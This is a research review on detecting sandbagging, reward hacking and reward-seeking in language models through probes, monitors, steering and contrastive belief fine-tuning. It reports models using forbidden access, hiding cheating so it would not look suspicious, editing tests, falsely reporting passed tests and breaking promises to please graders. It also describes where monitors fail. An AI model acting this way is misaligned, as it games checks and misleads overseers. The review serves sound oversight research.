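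How much knowledge a sandbagging model represents may depend on how it sandbags. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that strategic deception probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth, because the model has to keep its story consistent and decide when it is safe to lie. A model that chooses plausible wrong answers would fit that description. Cedar might not, because it learned to reproduce the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and could perhaps do that without first working out the right answer. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such training may produce a reflex with little understanding behind it.

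### Searching real evaluations

Outside these experiments, evaluators mostly look for sandbagging in text. Bloom and Cooney's post describes a search of 2,700 transcripts from the institute's own tests in early 2025. Another model, used as a monitor, flagged 12 of them as possible sandbagging, but human reviewers found that all 12 were false alarms. The monitor had caught 84% of the sandbagging in a trial with about 100 artificial transcripts, so it could have missed some real cases, especially subtle ones.

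Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that scored above a low threshold. One showed possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had to predict some data, found the true values through access it wasn't supposed to use, and used them to build several unfairly accurate solutions. It submitted one with a larger error because a near-perfect result "would look suspicious". Anthropic calls this concerning but not a central example of sandbagging, since the model's stated motive was to hide cheating rather than to appear less capable.

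An estimate of expected success would probably not have caught this case, because the model's solution was still good enough to pass. It might also have raised false alarms elsewhere. In four of the other transcripts, the model found a way to cheat, declined to use it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer, which in some cases scored zero. If an estimate of the grader's reward had risen when the model found the exploit, there would have been a large gap between expected and actual reward, even though the model was behaving well.

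### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of an expected-success reading on a sandbagging model. The probes in these studies target deception, known falsehoods or withheld knowledge. Taylor and colleagues list self-evaluation, uncertainty and calibration among the methods they did not investigate. The review of the field in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) mentions only monitoring written reasoning and probing for deception as ways to detect sandbagging.

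Models like Cedar would suit such a test because their full ability can be measured by giving them the password. A researcher could fit a success probe to Cedar's work with the password, then apply it to the same kind of questions without the password. If the probe's reading stayed high while the answers got worse, it would be tracking ability, and the shortfall calculation could use it. If the reading fell along with the answers, it would be tracking what the model was about to do, and Cedar would look like an honest model with 8 billion parameters.

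## Could it warn of reward hacking?

A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. Unlike sandbagging, which hides what a model can do, reward hacking makes its work look better than it is. An overseer who sees only a good score therefore has little reason to look closer.

Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the automatic tests try 7, 10 and 13. A model could write a program that returns the expected answer for those three numbers and "not prime" for everything else. If the model's estimates reflect what the program does, its estimate of the grader's reward might be 0.95 and its estimate of correctness 0.10. An overseer who could read both would see a gap of 0.85.

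An honest mistake should produce little gap between the two estimates. A general function that passes the three tests but wrongly counts 1 as prime also earns reward for incorrect code, but the model probably believes the function is right, so both estimates could be near 0.9. The gap picks out flaws that the model recognizes, so it would miss a model that had come to regard special-casing the tests as legitimate. It could also flag a harmless program if the model knows that its best attempt is incomplete and that the tests are too weak to reveal this.

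Both readings also contain errors, so, as with a critic's values, only a large gap is worth investigating.

Reward hacking is a behaviour, and a model can do it without being a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that directly targets its grader's judgments.

### Measuring the parts separately

The closest study to this proposal is Beigi, Jin and Huang's *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the grader. The tests had three planted weaknesses, which a program could exploit by creating an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the test run early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which did not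 affect the training reward, to measure whether the programs worked.

By the end of training, the pass rate was 86% on the incomplete tests and 12% on the complete ones. About 65% of the model's programs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities during training:

- assessing whether a solution is correct;
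- predicting whether a limited grader would accept it;
- explaining how a solution could be accepted despite being wrong.

The first two resemble the correctness and grader-reward estimates. The third is knowledge of a method and has no counterpart among the estimates discussed so far.

To measure these abilities, they showed every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) the same collection of problems and solutions. It included sound solutions, partly correct ones that passed the incomplete tests, hacks and ordinary failures. Using the same solutions matters because the model's own programs change during training. On those programs, a probe that merely recognized the always-equal object would give higher readings as the model used that trick more often, even if the model's understanding of it had not changed. With a fixed collection, any change in the readings must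 come from the model.

The model saw a problem, a solution and one of three questions, but no test results. It answered in its own words, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers computed a direction for each ability from the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model answered. They averaged the hidden states for high-scoring answers and subtracted the average for low-scoring ones.

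On held-out examples, the directions predicted high scores with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for the grader's verdict and 0.85 for exploits. They did nearly as well on types of exploit that weren't used to construct them (0.82, 0.86 and 0.81).

However, the scoring rules reward a clear, specific assessment, whatever its conclusion. A detailed answer can earn a 5 for correctness assessment whether it says that a hack is correct or explains why it is wrong. A high reading on the correctness direction therefore means that the model is about to give a clear verdict, not that the solution is probably right. The first two directions don't measure the quantities given as 0.95 and 0.10 in the prime-number example.

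The model's reasoning about the fixed hacks is more informative. At step 40 of training, it defended 82% of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one example from step 40, the model submits an always-equal object and seems to believe that this solves the problem. By step 140, it writes that the object does not solve the problem but that the tests will accept it. If the model's internal estimates followed its reasoning, a gap alarm would have worked late in training but missed many of the first hacks.

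### Does the warning come early enough?

The three abilities appeared in order, and all of them appeared before hacking became common:

| What appears | Step at which it shows in hidden states | Step at which it shows in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Prediction of the grader's verdict | 43 | 47 |
| Explanation of exploits | 96 | 103 |
| Hacks reach 25% of programs and stay there | – | 164 |

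These steps depend on the chosen thresholds. "Before hacking" here means before *frequent* hacking, since the model had already submitted an always-equal object by step 40. The model may have learned to explain the trick from using it. Probing the hidden states gave only four to seven steps' more warning than asking the model, so most of the early warning was available without a probe.

The model's answers still helped to forecast hacking. Beigi and colleagues calculated a combined score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of current programs were hacks, those with a high combined score reached an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The high-scoring group also overtook checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time but had low scores,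 which reached 25%. The combined score also rose about 45 steps before the model began to give more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding.

The forecasts come from models already being trained with a flawed grader. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting model alone isn't enough to predict when hacking will begin, because that also depends on the rest of the training setup. A model that rarely hacks at first may find an exploit and quickly start relying on it. An overseer would therefore have to repeat the measurement during training.

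Changing the grader showed that the score measures whether the model can hack rather than whether it is hacking. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training one copy with the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% of programs to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, but the combined score hardly moved from about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking rose to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A high score would therefore be a false alarm about the program the retrained copy is writing now, but a correct warning that hacking would return if the tests became exploitable again.

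To see whether the directions affect behaviour, Beigi and colleagues removed all three from the hidden states. The hack rate dropped by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions. Accuracy on coding problems with no grader barely changed, from 61% to 59%. The model also wrote fewer of the partly correct programs that pass the incomplete tests, and more programs that failed outright. The directions therefore seem to help the model pass the tests legitimately as well as by hacking. Because the researchers removed all three together, the result can't show whether a *difference* between expected reward and correctness drives hacking.

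The fixed solutions would allow a more direct experiment. Each one has a known result on both sets of tests, so a researcher could train one probe to predict whether a solution passes the incomplete tests and another to predict whether it passes the complete tests, then compute the difference between the two predictions. The partly correct programs would show whether this difference distinguishes hacks from honest work that happens to pass the incomplete tests.

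### When the task is going badly

A model may be more likely to hack when honest work is failing. If so, a low estimate of goal success could warn of hacking even if nobody can measure the gap. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) tested a related idea. Models wrote 1,774 short stories, none involving cheating, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano went well or badly. The difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of story gave a "task badness" direction.

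When the researchers told a model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time, the reading along the direction rose with N until about ten failures. It didn't rise with the number of seconds the tests had taken, so it wasn't just responding to large numbers.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before it first edited a test, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's overall size, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in runs without cheating. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed alarm level would have worked, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in the others.

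After the model cheated, the reading fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, while in honest runs it stayed at 5.6%. If the reading reflected the program's correctness, it should have stayed high, because cheating did not improve the program. The fall is consistent with an estimate of whether the model will pass the tests. But it may have a simpler cause, since a model that has tampered with the tests no longer sees failure messages.

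Steering against the direction reduced cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%. The direction mixes mood with information about the task, and the researchers separated the two. Steering against the mood part alone reduced cheating to 33%, while steering against the task part alone reduced it to 70%, so most of the effect may not come from an estimate of success. Doubling the original steering strength eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

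The direction is almost at right angles to the value axis, perhaps because the two came from such different material. It also works less well in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it separated hacks from honest successes, but it didn't separate hacks from honest failures, which an overseer needs it to do. Gemma-4-31B showed the rise on one benchmark but not on another, where the instructions didn't say clearly whether the shortcut was forbidden.

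### Detecting the hack itself

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They passed the models' hidden states through sparse autoencoders and trained a classifier to tell which version had produced each token. They then averaged the classifier's outputs over a response to get its hacking score.

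Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the classifier on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, treating GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as correct. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks, because if 90% were, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95.

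The timing of the signal also varied, peaking early in the reasoning in Llama and growing towards the end in Qwen. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) extends this kind of monitoring to models that take actions, combining it with entropy and the context of the decision to estimate the risk of an action before the model takes it.

The labels record which version of the model wrote the text, not whether a particular response was a hack, so the classifier could learn any trace that the fine-tuning left behind. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoided this by using a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. Another model labelled the sentences in Qwen's work on impossible programming tasks that moved towards a hack or declined one. The researchers found a direction for each kind by subtracting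 the average hidden state of the other sentences in the same run from the hidden states of the labelled ones. They then subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction to remove what the two share, such as a signal that the model is about to act.

The reading tends to spike before a hack. Its maximum over the last stretch of reasoning was a better predictor than its average of whether the next action would be a hack. Meek and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on the reading and pushed the hidden state back whenever the reading exceeded it. With one choice of ceiling, hacking fell from 27% to 3% of 60 runs, and the model solved 77% of the original, solvable problems, compared with 75% before. Stronger settings brought hacking to zero. Written principles against hacking reduced it to 2%, but one sentence telling the model to disregard such rules undid most of that reduction.

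Both monitors are trained to recognize a kind of behaviour, not to read a value estimate, which predicts an outcome. If the developer repaired the prime-number tests so that special-casing no longer passed, a grader-reward estimate for the program should fall from 0.95 to nearly zero. A hacking monitor's reading should stay the same, because the program still special-cases the tests. The direction from Meek and colleagues also seems to represent trickery more than expected reward. The words it promotes include "disguised", "trick" and "cunning", and steering towards it made characters in short stories lie more often.

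This difference matters in practice because some hacks fail. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B and labelled each for whether the model tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut passed the tests. Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits recognized attempts poorly, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65, while monitors trained on attempts scored between 0.95 and 1.00. A gap between expected reward and correctness should appear whenever the model expects a hack to work, even if the hack fails, but it might also miss failed attempts if the model expects the failure.

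### What a probe has to beat

A hack leaves evidence in the finished work, so a probe is useful only if it adds information beyond what we get from reading that work. In one small experiment that illustrates this, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic using a faulty grader. The grader accepted the correct answer but also the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 25 − 12 + 5 it accepted both 18 and 42.

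The model never found this flaw by itself. The researcher had to print the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, show an example of copying it, and make the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model then stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

A linear probe on the generated tokens separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the hint identified every hack without access to hidden states, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began its answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, close to guessing.

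One objection is that this hack was too crude to need a probe, whereas a capable model might hide an exploit in plausible work. The researcher tried to produce this by rewarding only answers that showed several steps of working, but the tiny model did the sums without cheating, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about disguised hacks in larger models, but it does show that a probe's near-perfect AUROC is not evidence that the probe is needed.

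Jiang, Li and colleagues made the same comparison on a much larger scale. As a stricter control, they ranked attempts only against other attempts at the same problem.

| What the monitor uses | Average AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden states while the model writes | 0.987 |
| 22 simple features of the finished code and tests | 0.985 |
| Both | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the work | 0.785 |

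Simple features, such as whether the tests' inputs and outputs appear in the code, detect reward hacking as well as the hidden states do. Combining the two reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.5% to 0.3%. The hidden states can also be used to detect hacking before the code is finished, with an AUROC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the last response. However, the same monitor scored only 0.634 in a different coding environment.

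Even the combined monitor would raise many false alarms where hacking is rare. It caught 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts on a dataset whose prompts encouraged shortcuts. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of attempts contained a shortcut, and at that rate fewer than half of the monitor's flags would be correct.

This dataset can't show that hidden states reveal hacks nobody could find in the output. GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels by reading the code, the tests and the results, so a good enough reader could find every hack it labelled. Qwen3-8B did poorly as a judge because it is a small model, and a stronger judge would make a fairer comparison.

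A probe also has to outperform a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which may be easier after training on a flawed reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models that learned to hack at least 59% of the time on coding tasks, and at least 93% on tasks where the reward depended on length or on another model's judgment. Monitors often missed the hacks. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the solution. It didn't help on the tasks that another model judged.

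Those are also the tasks where checking the output is hardest. A complete set of tests can expose a program that special-cases 7, 10 and 13, but no such test exists for an essay written to please a flawed judge. If the model represents both that the judge will like the essay and that the essay is poor, the gap could reveal something that neither the text nor the reasoning does. To test this, experts would need to grade the essays independently of the judge. The method would also need to be compared with the simplest alternative, which is to ask the model directly whether the judge will like the essay and whether the essay is good.

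## Can internal readings show that a model is working for its grader?

A reward-seeking model chooses its actions based on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scoring script in a test, or a monitor that checks the model's work in ordinary use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. A model might think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, but not in casual conversation. It might seek approval for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding further training that would change it. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present, so the definition covers both.

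An overseer usually can't detect reward-seeking by watching what a model does. If a complete set of tests checks the median function, a model trying to pass the tests and a model trying to help the user will both write a correct function. More tasks of the same kind won't separate them, just as more levels with the coin at the far right wouldn't have shown that the CoinRun agents ignored the coin. The two models behave differently only when the grader is flawed or absent. Adding such cases to training may not help, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly will score well on them too.

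A model can hack its reward without seeking reward. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" and do so out of habit, without considering what scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the reverse is also possible. A model that keeps a promise only because it expects the grader to check for honesty is seeking reward without hacking anything.

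A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is working for its grader. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But on tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a model acted for the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning.

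### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

An obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it over the user's, but capable models may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking the grader's approval even though its choice looked like loyalty to the user.

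Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, change the model's beliefs through training instead. They fine-tune it on artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though some claim were true. The documents describe only what the grader and other parties prefer, not how AI models respond, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

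In early experiments, the researchers gave models a belief about one party's preferences at a time. This didn't work, because a model could assume that another party shared those preferences. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about its user might adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes the user likes it too.

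The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, split evenly between the two parties. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

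If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that tends to use comprehensions regardless of who prefers them would use them equally often in both copies, so the gap would be zero. A negative gap means the model favours the users' preference over the grader's.

### What the behaviour shows

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had learned to please. In the grader-pleasing version, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the rate of comprehensions by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that its training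 had not fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That may be right, but then it is unclear which party this version had learned to please, so those three results can't confirm that the method works.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If the grader gap had grown only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, the other gaps would probably have grown too. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

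Choosing between comprehensions and loops is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The percentages show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
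|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports most gaps in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the early gap is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76), or about 0.7, and the late gap is about 4.2. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

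The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, which might mean it already expected the grader to reward finishing the task. But the researchers suspect that documents about honesty make a model somewhat more honest no matter who wants the honesty. The comparison between the two copies avoids that problem because both read about honesty.

An independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the figures were 15 and 2. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted the hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. Hacking and reward-seeking seem to increase together in these models, even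 though neither requires the other.

The trend over training comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. The original researchers warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous in this way, because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

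### Grader awareness in hidden states

Anthropic has looked for signs of graders in its models' hidden states during training. Claude Mythos Preview wrote down its worry about looking suspicious, but hidden states might reveal similar thoughts that a model keeps out of its transcript. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises the findings from the system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models:

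| Model | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | A monitor that reads hidden states | Signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Linear probes | The model represents more exploitable and less exploitable environments differently, and the difference grows over training |
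| Claude Fable 5 | Steering against the representation of the grader | The model's behaviour changes and its training reward falls |

The 5% figure depends on how often the monitor is wrong. If it caught 80% of the episodes with grader awareness and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the true share would be about 3.8%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the true share could be zero. The Fable 5 card also finds only small correlations between its different measures of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A count from any single method may therefore depend as much on the method as on the model.

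The steering result is the most informative of the three, because it suggests that the model uses its representation of the grader to earn reward. But the fall in reward doesn't show that the model aims for the grader's approval, because a model trying to help its user could use such a representation too. For example, if the tests accept an answer only on the last line, a helpful model that represents this rule will put its answer there, and will lose reward if steering disrupts that representation.

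A model can know that it is being graded and still be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may recognise that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards it for always following instructions. An awareness probe would give a high reading even though the model's estimate of the reward was wrong. A correct estimate would not show that the model is seeking reward, since a model can work out what the grader rewards and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe Anthropic's results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

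Overseers can find it hard to judge whether a model is aware of its situation, even when they can read its reasoning. By the end of the capabilities training, some of the model's reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if the reward doesn't target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average level depends on how strongly the trait varies together with reinforcement. Take eight rollouts, six of which pass, and suppose that three of the passing rollouts mention the grader and neither of the failing ones does. If training copied rollouts in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader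 would rise from 3/8 to 3/6:

change in trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward = 0.094 / 0.75 = 0.125

The mentions may just be more common in rollouts that pass for other reasons, without helping them pass. In a simulation with a very small policy trained by GRPO, the trait was not part of the reward function. It still became more common when it was correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative, as the equation predicts.

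Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only up to 10 times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced by all 10,000 updates in both cases.

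*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the variety to grow by roughly the same factor each time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a single goal that applies in every context may have an advantage because it is reinforced in more circumstances. A model that seeks reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal also has a goal that applies in every context, but it needs to reason about when to stop seeking reward. Training never uses that reasoning, so it might fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

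The problem with this argument is that "do what the user wants" is just as general as "do what the grader rewards", so variety in the training environments alone should favour both over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the two disagree. If the grader rewards what users want in 950 of 1,000 environments and has exploitable flaws in the other 50, a model that serves its users loses reward only in those 50. The pressure towards reward-seeking comes from that 5%, so repairing the graders might reduce it more than cutting the variety would. How common each strategy is before training also matters, which could be one reason the trend appears in o3 and not in Olmo.

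These theories predict which behaviours spread, but not what happens inside the model. A model can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without estimating reward. But a model that satisfies thousands of different graders by working out what each one rewards has to predict their verdicts somehow. An overseer would therefore most expect to find an estimate of grader reward in a model whose training was varied.

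### Reading value in both copies

The contrastive method could show whether a value reading follows the grader or someone else. The main experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* record only what the two copies do. Jiang and colleagues, who built the value axis, read hidden states but didn't change what their models believed about a grader. A combined test would place the same two programs, one with comprehensions and one with loops, in each copy's response and read the value axis on each program.

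Suppose copy A believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops, and copy B believes the reverse. Some invented readings show how the comparison would work:

| | Comprehensions | Loops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In both copies, the reading is higher for comprehensions, perhaps because the axis is linked to shorter code. Subtracting one copy's difference from the other's removes that shared effect and leaves a gap of 0.04 in the grader's favour.

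The design would also remove an ambiguity in the Wood Labs experiment, where readings may have been higher on evaluations only because the criteria for success were clearer. Both copies have equally clear criteria and differ only in which party is behind them.

A gap in the grader's favour could still mean two things. The model may be pursuing the grader's approval and expecting to get it, or it may merely be predicting the grader's verdict while working for someone else. To tell these apart, a researcher could run the test on models with known loyalties. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions of gpt-oss-120b would suit this better than the user-pleasing one, whose loyalty is in doubt. The three kinds of estimate predict different results:

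| If the reading is a | Grader-pleasing version | Leadership-pleasing version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-success estimate | Follows the grader | Follows the leadership |
| Grader-reward estimate | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
| Correctness estimate | Follows neither | Follows neither |

An overseer could learn which party a model is working for only from a goal-success estimate. A grader-reward estimate would look the same in a loyal model and a reward-seeker, because both can know what the grader rewards. The same is true of probes that researchers train to predict whether a flawed set of tests will accept a program. If the reading followed neither party, it might be tracking correctness, since both programs work, or the copies might not have recalled the documents while reading the code, as happened in some of the behavioural experiments.

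The researcher would first have to build a value axis for gpt-oss-120b. Two checks would then make the result easier to trust. Fine-tuning on the documents could change what the axis represents, so the researcher could confirm in each copy that it still separates success from failure in the original guessing game. The researcher could also test a pair of copies that set users against European law, with no grader involved, to see how much the reading moves when any two parties disagree.

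The behavioural gap already measures reward-seeking in these models, so a value reading would have to reveal something the gap doesn't. It might do that in more capable models, which could notice that someone had planted a belief and avoid acting on it. If such a model's behaviour showed no gap but its value readings showed a large one, an overseer would have reason to investigate.

The promise task would be a harder test because what the grader rewards can conflict with honesty. The researcher could compare the reading just before the model uses the forbidden tool with the reading just before it admits that it can't finish. In the late o3 checkpoint, a goal-success estimate should be higher before the tool use in the copy that believes the grader rewards finishing, and higher before the admission in the copy that believes the grader rewards honesty. In a model that keeps its promises for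 their own sake, the estimate should be higher before the admission in both copies.

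## What happens when the estimate is used in training?

Reading a model's value estimate doesn't change the model. Developers may also want to use the estimate in training, either to make the updates less noisy or to reward work that no automatic test can grade. Whether the estimate can still be trusted afterwards depends largely on where it enters the training calculation.

### Baseline or reward

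Training can subtract the reading from the grader's reward as a baseline. Let π(y) be the probability of a response y, r(y) its reward and b the baseline. On average, an update moves the model's weights in the direction

Σ π(y) · (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)

where the sum covers every possible response, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest. Since ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), the baseline's part of the sum is

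Σ π(y) · b · ∇log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y)

b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇(Σ π(y)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the baseline adds nothing to the average update, and training does not directly push the reading up. If the reading v(y) replaces r(y) as the reward, the average update instead pushes the model towards higher readings, whether or not the answers improve.

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to give a right answer with a reading of 0.6 or a wrong one with a reading of 0.9. If the true reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, a baseline of 0.75 gives them advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. Raising the baseline to 0.95 changes these to +0.05 and −0.95, but the difference is still 1, so training favours the right answer as much as before. If the reading replaces the true reward and the baseline is 0.75, the advantages are −0.15 for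 the right answer and +0.15 for the wrong one, so training makes the wrong answer more common.

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the response it applies to. If training subtracted each response's own reading, it would maximize r(y) − v(y), which penalizes high readings. POISE, the method of Choi and colleagues, avoids this by taking each baseline from other responses.

### One probe in several roles

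*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, compared several uses of a single correctness probe. Its main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small. The task was Countdown, in which the model must use each of three or four small numbers once in an equation that gives a target number. A simple program can check the answer. The researchers first trained the model on the program's verdicts, then fitted a linear probe to its hidden state at the end of the reasoning. On 406 new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

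| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing among 16 answers | 67.0% correct, compared with 54.9% for a single answer (+12.1 points) |
| Deciding when to abstain | 98% correct when the model answers only the half with the highest readings |
| Serving as the only reward | Accuracy during training falls from 57.2% to 32.1% (−25 points) |
| Multiplying the checker's score | 61.1% correct, compared with 58.3% for the checker's score alone |
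| Choosing 4 of every 8 responses to train on | 59.8% correct, compared with 58.3% without selection |
| Serving as a baseline | Not tested |

When the probe was the only reward, its average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99 as accuracy fell. The reading and the accuracy stayed close together for the first 30 steps, so there was little early warning. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 points.

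In a second run, which started from the model before reinforcement learning, every response by the end had at least three of seven stock features, such as the phrases "let me" and "step by step". After ordinary training, only 15% of responses had that many. Tidy reasoning tended to appear with right answers in the probe's training data, so the probe gave it high readings even when the arithmetic was wrong.

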